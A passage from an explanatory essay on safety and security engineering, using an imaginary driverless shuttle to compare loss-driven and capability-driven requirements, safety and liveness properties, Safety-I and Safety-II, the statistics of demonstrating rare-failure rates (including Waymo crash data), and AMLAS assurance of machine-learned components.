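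The medium design scores highest at any weight between about 107 and 500 points, so the councillors need to agree on the weight roughly but not exactly. Everett cites US government values for preventing one death that range from $6.2 million to $20.3 million. A similar threefold increase here, from 200 points to 600, would put the slow design ahead of the medium one, 280 to 240.

HSE's approach requires the option with the lowest remaining risk unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it measures each option against the present situation. Suppose the town already runs the fast shuttle and keeps the value of 200 points. Changing to the slow shuttle would lose 350 passengers a day and gain 1.8 × 200 = 360 points of safety. The sacrifice is smaller than the benefit, so the town would have to choose the slow design, even though the medium design has a much better score.

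If the town already runs the medium shuttle, switching to the slow one means carrying 200 fewer passengers in exchange for 0.4 × 200 = 80 points of safety. The sacrifice is two and a half times the benefit, and HSE's guidance doesn't settle whether that is "gross". Under an ordinary proportionality test, the town could probably keep the medium shuttle. The dispute over the word "gross" in nuclear regulation could therefore decide a case like this if the same change applied to shuttles.

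Everett proposes a way to choose a design without first putting a value on life. For each design, the engineers calculate the highest value they could put on the lives at risk before the project stopped being worthwhile, then choose the design for which that value is highest. His formula for a space mission in which failure also kills the crew is (*PR* − *C*)/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of success, *R* the value of the mission's results and *C* the cost.

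A simple version for the shuttle divides its net benefit by its injury rate. If running costs are ignored, the slow design scores highest, with 400/0.2 = 2,000, against 1,000 for the medium design and 375 for the fast one. But a shuttle that carried 50 people a day with a rate of 0.01 would score 5,000, which suggests that running costs matter. If each of the three designs has a running cost equal to the value of 350 passengers a day, the scores become 250, about 417 and 200, and the medium design scores highest. The slow and medium designs tie when the cost equals the value of 300 passengers a day. Everett's method avoids one contested number, but the choice of design in this example depends on another, the running cost.

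His paper is more persuasive about the options themselves. A claim that a system is as safe as reasonably practicable depends on a sustained search for safer alternatives, because each rule can only be applied to designs that someone has proposed. Suppose the engineers fit the medium shuttle with a better detector, and the shuttle then carries 580 passengers a day with 0.45 injuries per million km. It meets the limit, carries 180 more people than the slow design and has the highest score, 490. If the detector is affordable, the town can meet the limit and get the highest score with the same design.

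## Can each approach be restated in the terms of the other?

An engineer can rewrite any line on either of the imaginary shuttle's two lists to fit the other. "Carry 20 passengers an hour" becomes "never lose the ability to carry 20 passengers an hour", and "never strike a pedestrian" becomes "be able to stop for every pedestrian". If the rewriting changed nothing important, the two approaches would differ only in wording.

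### Capability as something to lose

Ross and colleagues count a system's capability among its assets. They consider it protected only if the system meets its performance expectations and delivers nothing beyond what people intended and authorised. By that test, a shuttle that carries 17 passengers an hour instead of the expected 20 has suffered a loss, even if nothing has broken and nobody has attacked it. They also count it as a loss when a system does what its designers intended but not what its users intended, as when the shuttle stops at the back gate of the pool, as specified, but the swimmers expected the front.

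Brtis and McEvilley treat any reduction in the ability to satisfy stakeholders as a loss. Under a definition this broad, every capability requirement has a corresponding loss, which is the failure to meet it.

But a reduction has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose a town replaces a bus that carries 15 passengers an hour with a shuttle that should carry 20 but manages 17. That is a loss of three passengers an hour compared with the plan, but a gain of two compared with the bus. Engineers can't tell which comparison is right by examining the shuttle. Somebody has to decide what the system should deliver before lost capability can go on a list of losses, so that entry in the loss-driven list comes from the capability-driven one.

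The rewriting also works only on requirements that somebody has already written. If the engineers negate every line of the timetable, they get a list of late, full and cancelled shuttles, but not the risk of hitting a child behind a parked van. To find that risk, they have to ask what people who never ride the shuttle could lose, which is how a loss-driven team starts.

In her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts a failed mission, a delayed launch and a damaged reputation as losses, alongside deaths. A definition of loss this broad doesn't separate the two approaches, but the role each requirement plays can still distinguish them. Leveson distinguishes a system's goals from its constraints, which limit how the system may pursue those goals.

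The town's earlier comparison of three shuttle designs shows what this changes. When safety was the constraint, set as a limit on injuries, only the slow design qualified. If the town instead makes capability the constraint, by requiring at least 600 passengers a day, and then minimizes injuries, it buys the medium design. The choice changes even though the town has the same information and cares about the same two things.

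### Protection as something to deliver

Some security engineers do the reverse and describe protection as a result that the system delivers. Rick Dove, who chairs INCOSE's working group on systems security, has led much of this work. INCOSE expects security to be as basic to system design by 2035 as performance and safety are now. In *Security in the Future of Systems Engineering (FuSE)*, Dove, Willett and colleagues (2021) set out a roadmap of eleven concepts for getting there, including capability-based security engineering.

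Dove (2022), in *Capability-Based Security Engineering for Strategy Formulation and Stakeholder Alignment*, defines a capability as a desired result, stated without reference to the solution that produces it. By this definition, "strangers can't find out who rode the shuttle" is a capability, and "install this brand of encryption" is one solution that could help deliver it. A supplier could also use cameras that blur faces before recording, which nobody would offer if the order were for encryption. Calling this kind of privacy a capability stretches the word's usual meaning only slightly, since privacy is something that passengers obtain.

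Dove complains that security work often starts late, and starts from whatever products are available. Engineers conventionally class security as a non-functional requirement, a quality of the system rather than something it does, so they give it less attention. He also traces the problem to the early 2000s, when the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, separated security functions from assurance. Developers then built systems without those functions, and other companies sold them as add-ons.

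People on a project also want different things. *Democratizing Systems Security* (Dove, Winstead and colleagues, 2023) describes buyers who want delivery without delays, managers who want no surprises, developers who want to avoid rework, and users who want something they can understand. A strict login rule for the shuttle's remote supervisor could annoy all of them. Most of them probably won't follow a specialist who defends the rule by describing methods of attack, but they can all judge a result such as "no stranger can drive the shuttle".

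Willett (2021), in *Security as a Functional Requirement*, wants projects to have no separate security requirements, only system requirements, some of which cover security. One of his examples is that the system shall "disclose data to only authorized users".

The requirement that only authorised employees can open the shuttle's footage looks like a function, but the word "only" makes it a prohibition too. Testers can confirm in a few minutes that an authorised employee can open the footage, but to confirm that nobody else can, they have to look for every other route to it, including the contractor's laptop and forgotten backups. Calling the requirement functional may well get it into the budget earlier, but the team still needs the same evidence.

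Translating a loss into a function can also leave something out. The function "brake for any pedestrian in the shuttle's path" is useful because an engineer can start designing from it, but a shuttle that always did this could still roll backwards into someone at a stop. "Never strike a pedestrian" covers that accident and others that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why one roadmap contains both

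The 2021 roadmap also lists loss-driven engineering as a separate concept, but Dove and colleagues combine the two in the phrase "loss-driven, needs-oriented, capability-based". In the method they planned to develop, losses are the problem to be solved, and capabilities describe the result that people want without saying how to achieve it. The right-hand column applies their four levels to the shuttle.

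| Level | What it contains | Passenger footage |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Problems, found by asking about losses | Passengers won't accept strangers learning where they travel |
| Goals | Desired results, stated as capabilities | Only authorised staff can find out who was on board |
| Strategies | High-level requirements | Keep as little footage as possible and control who sees it |
| Tactics | Functional requirements | Delete recordings after a day, and check each viewer's identity |

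Losses come first because most people can answer questions about them. Few stakeholders know how attackers get into a system, but they can usually name what they must not lose and what they could do without for a while. Dove and colleagues think this takes common sense and no security expertise. That is probably true of obvious losses, but less true of others. A passenger, for example, may need someone more suspicious to point out that a month of footage from one stop would show a burglar when her house is empty.

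Each approach has also been described in the terms of the other. Dove's 2022 list of variations of capability-based engineering had three entries, none with "loss" in its name. The 2023 paper adds a fourth, "loss oriented requirements engineering", and cites the NIST guide for it. So the paper treats the guide's approach as a kind of capability-based engineering, while the guide treats capability as one of the assets to protect from loss. Mark Winstead co-wrote both the guide and the paper. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because "loss" and "capability" are each broad enough to include the other.

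The 2023 paper draws on workshops and earlier literature. It doesn't include a project that tried the combined approach, and it leaves research on the costs and benefits of getting stakeholders to agree for later.

Dove used to regard security as a non-functional requirement, but *Toward an Anti-Security Security Primer for Systems Engineers* (Dove, 2024) treats it as a prerequisite for any function, because a system that an attacker has stopped delivers nothing. He calls the new goal "functional perseverance". The primer became INCOSE's *Systems Engineer's Security Primer*, and Dove (2025) presented its material in *Systems Engineering with Attitude*.

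His 2024 slides list both the needs and the "loss concerns" of eight groups. Developers need productivity and worry about rework. Customers who buy a finished product need trustworthy operation and worry about losing dependability, which is almost the same thing. This overlap supports the idea that one approach can be restated in the other's terms, at least for the person answering. Asking about both needs and losses is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and a person may find one easier to describe than the other.

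### What someone might gain

In the December 2020 issue of INCOSE's magazine, Willett gives loss-driven engineering a different counterpart, opportunity-driven engineering. Loss-driven strategies keep a system viable (able to work) when something goes wrong, while opportunity-driven strategies keep it relevant (suited to what people want now). He also describes function-driven strategies, which get the system to do its job in the first place. He notes that getting a system to work and sustaining its value can take different strategies, just as getting rich may involve seeking risks and staying rich may involve avoiding them.

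A function-driven strategy for the shuttle gets 20 passengers an hour to the pool, while a loss-driven one keeps the service running at walking pace when there is mud on the camera. If the town builds a school near the route, an opportunity-driven strategy adds a stop there, which will be easier if the designers allowed for changes to the route. Without such a strategy, the service could stay safe and punctual but stop being useful, for example if the pool closes.

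Capability-driven engineering includes two jobs that are easy to confuse: delivering what stakeholders asked for and noticing when they want something else. A list of losses drawn up at the start of a project is unlikely to help with the second, because stakeholders can't lose something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new school service.

However, Willett doesn't keep loss and opportunity entirely separate. He describes opportunity-driven engineering partly as avoiding obsolescence, but his article on loss-driven engineering in the same issue lists being "dated" among the degrees of harm a system can suffer. An engineer could therefore place an outdated shuttle under either approach. Opportunity-driven engineering is also much less developed than loss-driven engineering. Willett names fields that could contribute to it, such as innovation and contingency planning, but writes that its solutions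 are still undetermined.

He uses a chess program to show why prohibitions aren't enough. If engineers gave it the rule "do no harm", it could never win, because a player has to sacrifice pieces. He suggests a rule to minimise harm instead.

### A shuttle that never moves

Computer scientists have a more exact version of the same problem. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property to prove about a program. A **safety property** means that something bad never happens, and a **liveness property** means that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, so never printing a wrong total is a safety property even if a wrong total couldn't hurt anyone.

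"The shuttle never drives into anyone" is a safety property, and "the shuttle eventually reaches the pool" is a liveness property. A shuttle that never moves satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. A shuttle that hits people on its way could still reach the pool.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published exact definitions in 1985. They treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable runs.

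- With a safety property, every violation happens at a definite point. If a run is unacceptable, then after some finite number of steps it is already beyond repair, whatever happens next.
- With a liveness property, no finite number of steps can put a run beyond repair. However badly it has gone so far, some continuation would make it acceptable.

They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In other words, whatever set of runs the engineers want, they can describe it by requiring one property of each kind. The proof is short enough to give here. Take any property *P*, and define two others:

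- *S*: the run never reaches a point from which *P* is impossible.
- *L*: the run satisfies *P*, or it reaches a point from which *P* is impossible.

*S* is a safety property, because a run violates it at the moment *P* becomes impossible. *L* is a liveness property, because after any number of steps a run can still continue in a way that satisfies *L*. If *P* is still possible, some continuation satisfies *P* and therefore *L*. If *P* is already impossible, every continuation satisfies *L*. A run that has both *S* and *L* must satisfy *P*, because the only other way to satisfy *L* is for *P* to become impossible, which *S* rules out. Any run that satisfies *P* also has both *S* and *L*.

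Let *P* be "the shuttle reaches the pool and never hits anyone". Only a collision makes *P* impossible, so *S* is "never hit anyone" and *L* is "reach the pool or hit someone". Hitting someone would satisfy *L* alone, but *S* rules that out, so together they require the shuttle to reach the pool without hitting anyone.

Most of the shuttle's capability requirements are formally safety properties, because they have a deadline or a fixed measuring period. A liveness property would require only that the shuttle eventually reach the pool, but the town wants it there in 24 minutes. If it hasn't arrived by then, nothing that happens later in the run can satisfy the requirement. Safety and liveness therefore can't be equated with loss prevention and capability, and the theorem doesn't prove that every specification has a loss part and a capability part.

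The analogy also fails for some losses. "A trapped passenger eventually gets out" is a liveness property, although a passenger staying trapped belongs on the list of losses. Other requirements fall outside the theorem because nobody can check them one run at a time. For example, a stranger may be able to work out who is on board from the door-opening times, depending on how those times differ between runs with different passengers. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named such requirements hyperproperties.

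Part of the analogy still holds and provides a practical check. If a parked shuttle would satisfy every line of a specification, the specification is missing something. The NIST guide nearly has this problem. Ross and colleagues describe an ideal secure system as one that starts in a secure state and moves only to other secure states, through secure transitions. They also let a system protect itself by going into a "secure halt". A shuttle kept locked in the depot would fit that description, but it would fail their fuller definition of security, which requires the system to deliver its capability despite adversity. They also accept that stakeholders may sometimes need a system to keep running in a state that isn't fully secure, as passengers would if the shuttle were taking them away from a fire.

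Under the formal definitions, "no arrival within 24 minutes" and "a collision" are both events at which a run goes wrong, which is why capability translates so easily into loss on paper. The definitions don't specify how bad an event is or who suffers it, so engineers have to get that information from somewhere else.

### Is safety a kind of success?

Safety researchers have a similar argument. In 2014 Erik Hollnagel contrasted two definitions of safety, which he calls Safety-I and Safety-II. Safety-I defines safety as a condition in which as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II treats it as a capability, the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

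Hollnagel starts from ordinary work, in which people constantly adjust what they do because they are short of time, staff or information. These adjustments usually make the work succeed and occasionally make it fail, so success and failure come from the same source. Because accidents are rare, an organisation that studies only its accidents ignores almost everything that happens in it. Designers also can't describe a hospital or an airline in enough detail to remove every hazard in advance. Hollnagel wants to keep the older approach, and a Flight Safety Foundation article quotes him describing the two as complementary.

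In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and Safety-I a straw man, because in 40 years she has not come across an industry that works as Hollnagel describes. She also rejects his claim that preventing harm competes with productivity. She argues that accidents are bad for output and that operators who aren't afraid of causing a tragedy can pay more attention to efficiency. Preventing harm often does help productivity, but not always, since a shuttle that slows down for pedestrians takes longer to arrive.

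Leveson's best argument, in *Safety-III* (2026), is that "going right" and "going wrong" aren't opposites. If a chemical plant goes right when it meets its daily quota and goes wrong when it releases toxic chemicals, it can do more of both. A hospital that raises its profits by cutting staff has also made something go right in the same sense. Hollnagel could reply that "going right" means having no accident. But he has also written that it is more important for things to go right than not to go wrong, and under that definition he would be comparing the absence of accidents with itself.

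Hollnagel's fuller definition avoids the problem in the chemical plant example, because few people would say that a plant had succeeded if it poisoned its neighbours. But to rule that plant out, somebody has to specify what success excludes, which will produce something much like a list of losses. For example, an operator who defines a successful trip as one that reaches the pool will count the trip on which the shuttle hit a cyclist as a success. Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that the stakeholders find unacceptable, which makes the list explicit. She isn't a neutral judge, because "Safety-III" is her name for her own approach, but she seems to be right on this point.

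Safety-II is more useful as advice about where to look. Suppose one of the shuttle's remote supervisors always slows it down outside the school at 15:30, although no procedure requires it. Her replacement may not share this habit. Investigators who study only accidents will never hear about it, but someone who watches the shuttle on an ordinary afternoon will notice it.

The two camps differ mainly over what to do next. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) contrasts Leveson's view with that of resilience engineers, who share Hollnagel's outlook. Leveson thinks a system that depends on people adapting is dangerous, because its designers haven't controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers think such dependence is unavoidable, because every design is incomplete. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues describe a similar choice for safety staff between centralised control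 and "guided adaptability".

Leveson would presumably put the 15:30 speed limit into the shuttle's software. A resilience engineer might worry about the day when school finishes early, and make sure the supervisor can still slow the shuttle herself. The town can do both, and Leveson's own table of approaches includes designing systems so that people can be flexible and handle unexpected events, so the two approaches differ less in practice than in language.

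Field studies haven't settled the dispute. Researchers, many of them in hospitals, have mostly observed and interviewed staff, and have found that staff often depart from written procedures to get the work done and that doing so sometimes prevents harm. These findings support Hollnagel's account of ordinary work, but they don't show that organisations have fewer accidents after adopting Safety-II. That would require a comparison with similar organisations that hadn't adopted it. Cooper (2020) argues in a critical review, *The Emperor has no clothes*, that the main ideas behind Safety-II are untested.

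The evidence for Leveson's side is also indirect. Leveson attributes the large fall in aviation accidents to the industry's habit of redesigning the whole system, including its organisations. The Flight Safety Foundation's article cites the same fall as a success for Safety-I, which Leveson says hardly anyone practises.

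## Why does good measured performance not show that serious losses are rare?

Suppose that in its first month the imaginary shuttle service ran 1,100 trips over 25 days, 97% of them left on time, and it hit nobody. If the month was typical, the long-run share of trips that leave on time is probably between 96% and 98%, which meets the town's target of 95%. The month is much weaker evidence that collisions are rare, because a service that hit someone every eight days on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of going 25 days without a collision.

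Every shuttle trip is either punctual or late, so each one is evidence about punctuality. Collisions are rare even for a fairly dangerous shuttle, so nearly all its trips look like those of a safe one.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose the shuttle has the same probability *p* of hitting someone on every trip, and what happens on one trip doesn't affect another. The probability of *n* trips in a row without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

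(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is very close to 3/*n*. Engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher than that. This means that if the true probability were higher, the shuttle would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

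About 300 trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. In the earlier comparison of shuttle designs, the town set a limit of 0.5 injuries per million km. Showing that a design meets that limit takes 6 million km without an injury, or 60 years for a fleet that covers 100,000 km a year. Showing a failure rate below one in ten million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a single machine. One failure raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the town would need about 95 years instead of 60.

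### From flight software to driverless cars

When computers were taking over the controls of aircraft, a common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each critical system. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why that isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from a single system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

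Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

Software can improve with each repair and still take far too long to become reliable enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first,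 so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about how reliable the software is. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). For example, after a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of a thousand more is 50%.

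Neither paper rules out that a system could be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. The difficulty is demonstrating such reliability before the system goes into service.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the argument to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the improvement. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the cars were no worse on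 injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### Why learned components make it harder

These calculations are optimistic for a system with a learned component because they assume that the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent, and the system stays the same.

A detector trained and tested on pictures from dry summer streets may do badly on a wet November evening, and engineers can't calculate its November performance from its summer results. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) worked on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to stay within two metres of a runway's centreline. Their earlier work had shown that unusual images could mislead the network, so they included a monitor to flag images unlike the training data. When the monitor flags an image, their model stops relying on it to estimate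 the aircraft's position. This helps only if the monitor detects unusual images, so the engineers have to test the monitor as well.

Test results can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds the pedestrian in all 300 pictures, but the pictures show only 30 people, ten times each. If the detector tends to find a person in all ten pictures or in none, the team has 30 trials rather than 300, and can claim only that the detector misses fewer than about 10% of people. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes an example with driverless cars in which consecutive failures increase the further testing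 needed.

For a related reason, adding a second detector helps less than it would if the two failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so separately developed programs tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But if all the misses were among the tenth of pedestrians who wear dark clothes at night, each detector would miss 10% of that group. Both would then miss one pedestrian in 1,000, even if their mistakes were independent within the group.

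An average can also hide total failure on a small group. If 100 of the 100,000 people in a test set use wheelchairs, a detector could miss every one of them and still score 99.9%. To claim that it misses under 1% of wheelchair users, the team needs about 300 of them in the test, and it must first think to treat them as a group.

Updates create a different problem, because the existing record comes from an earlier version of the system. Speakers told the committee behind the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that a model's performance could change significantly with every update. The committee says engineers have to repeat earlier tests after retraining. Those tests may catch common mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch a new fault that appears once in ten million miles. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that there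 is no limit to how much damage a bad repair to ordinary software can do.

### Starting from what is already known

The formula 3/*n* does not use any information about how the system was designed. Bayesian inference includes that information in a prior belief, then updates the belief with the test results. But few people can justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and when failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the ones they choose.

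In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that the car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. That confidence might come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

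The least favourable assumption is that the car either just meets that goal or is just worse than human drivers. The odds in its favour are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Let *p* be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and *ε* the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(*p* − *ε*), so the number of miles needed is

ln(19/9)/(*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million

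This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But if the assessor starts only 10% confident (odds of 1 to 9), the answer is 476 million miles.

With 90% initial confidence, a single death sharply raises the result of the same formula, to about 1.6 billion miles. The least favourable assumption is now that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. Much of the increase therefore depends on how close to perfection the assessor thinks a car could be, and that judgement is hard to justify.

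Zhao and colleagues extend the method to updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

The main weakness is the initial 90%. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a formula for how far a good track record can help. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products that all met the goal, and showing that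 each did would take a huge number of miles.

Which assumption is conservative also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad explain that the least favourable assumption for "the failure rate is below the limit" differs from the one for "the next million trips will be free of failures". Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses one claim's assumption to assess the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

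### Near misses, simulation and small fleets

Near misses and other precursor events are much more common than deaths, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. The death rate is the rate of precursor events multiplied by the fraction that lead to death. Engineers need data on deaths to estimate that fraction, and an update to the system can change it.

The number of safety-driver takeovers is a particularly weak precursor. Raising the shuttle detector's threshold, for example, would probably reduce takeovers while making the shuttle more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in takeovers useful for planning but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

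Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and it can run faster than real life. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, even their extreme requirement would take only 1.3 years of testing. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this. A car's driving software reacts many times a second, so simulation speeds up its testing much less. The simulated situations also have to occur about as often as they do on real roads, and engineers can only simulate situations they know about. For instance, replaying human drivers' fatal crashes can show whether a driverless car would have avoided them, but it won't reveal new kinds of crash that only driverless cars have.

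Eventually the developer has to put some vehicles on the road. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which uncertainty about safety makes large-scale use hard to justify, but only large-scale use can resolve that uncertainty. One response is to start with a small fleet and expand it as it accumulates miles without failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict the chance of no failures over a limited future period.

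Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows how slowly a developer would have to expand without any other evidence. For a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage, the stage can be only 1/19 as long as the failure-free record so far. Doubling the total would take about 14 such stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is only about 50%. Expanding in stages lets the developer stop after one failure, before thousands of vehicles have the same fault. However, it doesn't eliminate the risk, and it exposes pedestrians to a test they weren't asked to join.

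### What 271 million driverless miles can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that succeeded Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers in the same parts of five US metropolitan areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

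| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The result has been stable as the mileage has grown. In a comparison covering 56.7 million miles, published in a journal in 2025, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The latest figure is 93%.

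Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even with so few crashes, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's true rate is no higher than about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Bias is a more serious concern, since Waymo does the analysis. However, it uses crash reports that it must submit to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The analysis could favour Waymo's cars because it leaves a crash out of the serious category if Waymo can't get the police report in time, and because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Other details work against Waymo, such as people reporting fewer of their crashes. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering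 25 million miles, also compared the cars with recent models driven by people and found that Waymo's had 90% fewer injury claims. None of these concerns seems large enough to explain such a big difference.

Operating data are therefore now sufficient to show that this fleet injures fewer people, and seriously injures fewer, than human drivers do on the city streets where it operates. These are averages, and the reduction varies by crash type. Injury crashes were 96% less common at intersections, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

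Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than that would have a 20% chance of one death or none. If Waymo's cars are 80% safer, 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo (2026) gave its total at the end of March as just over 220 million, so it was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and at that pace would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

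The figures also combine many software releases. About 14 million miles without a serious injury would be enough to show that a new release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, and the whole fleet drives that far in less than a month. But showing that the release is no worse than earlier ones would take about 271 million miles without a serious injury, which is as far as the fleet has driven so far. Waymo decides beforehand whether each release is safe enough, using a safety case and tests rather than the crash record.

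The number of miles driven hardly matters for a loss that would affect the whole fleet at once, such as an attacker taking control of thousands of cars. The cars share software and networks, so a year in which no attack succeeds is closer to one trial than to millions. Five such years would support only the claim that the annual probability of a successful attack is below 45%.

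## How is loss-driven assurance applied to systems with learned components?

A learned component that detects pedestrians has no line of code defining a pedestrian that engineers could check against a safety requirement. They can only specify which outputs the component must give for which inputs, and how often it may be wrong. To assure it against a loss, they have to translate the loss into numerical requirements that they can test.

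### From a loss to a miss rate

The imaginary shuttle travels at 8 metres per second, and its brakes must take hold within half a second after a person comes closer than 20 metres. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, which leaves 0.3 seconds for the pedestrian detector. At ten pictures a second, the detector gets three pictures in that time. If the computer brakes as soon as the detector finds a person in any picture, the detector has to find the person in at least one of the three.

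The requirement also needs a failure rate, which should follow from how much loss is acceptable. Suppose people come that close 1,000 times a year, and the town accepts one late braking in ten years. The detector may then miss a person in all three pictures in one encounter out of 10,000. If its mistakes were independent, it could miss the person in 4.6% of pictures, because 0.046³ is about 1/10,000. But if whenever it misses someone in one picture it misses her in all three, perhaps because her coat matches the hedge, it may miss the person in only 0.01% of pictures.

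The same loss therefore leads to two requirements that differ by a factor of more than 400. The team can't tell from single-picture accuracy whether the shuttle is safe, so it also has to test sequences of pictures.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York procedure for building the safety case for one learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the procedure into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. The guidance is mainly for components that developers train on labelled data before use. York researchers extended AMLAS in 2025 to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

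*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example of loss-driven assurance for SMIRK, an emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. A radar finds an object on a collision course, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify whether it is a pedestrian. The team limited SMIRK to a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 separate items, from requirements to test logs.

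In the first stage, scoping, the team decides how much of each system safety requirement the learned component has to meet. The component may have to do less if another part of the system, or a person, can catch its mistakes. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian. They rated a miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. In a driverless shuttle, the same detector would need a stricter limit on misses because no driver could step in.

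The second stage turns the allocated requirements into measurable ones. SMIRK has to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The component must therefore recognise pedestrians whenever a collision is less than four seconds away. To avoid braking unnecessarily, it must also reject false detections that don't resemble its training data. The team then set numerical limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

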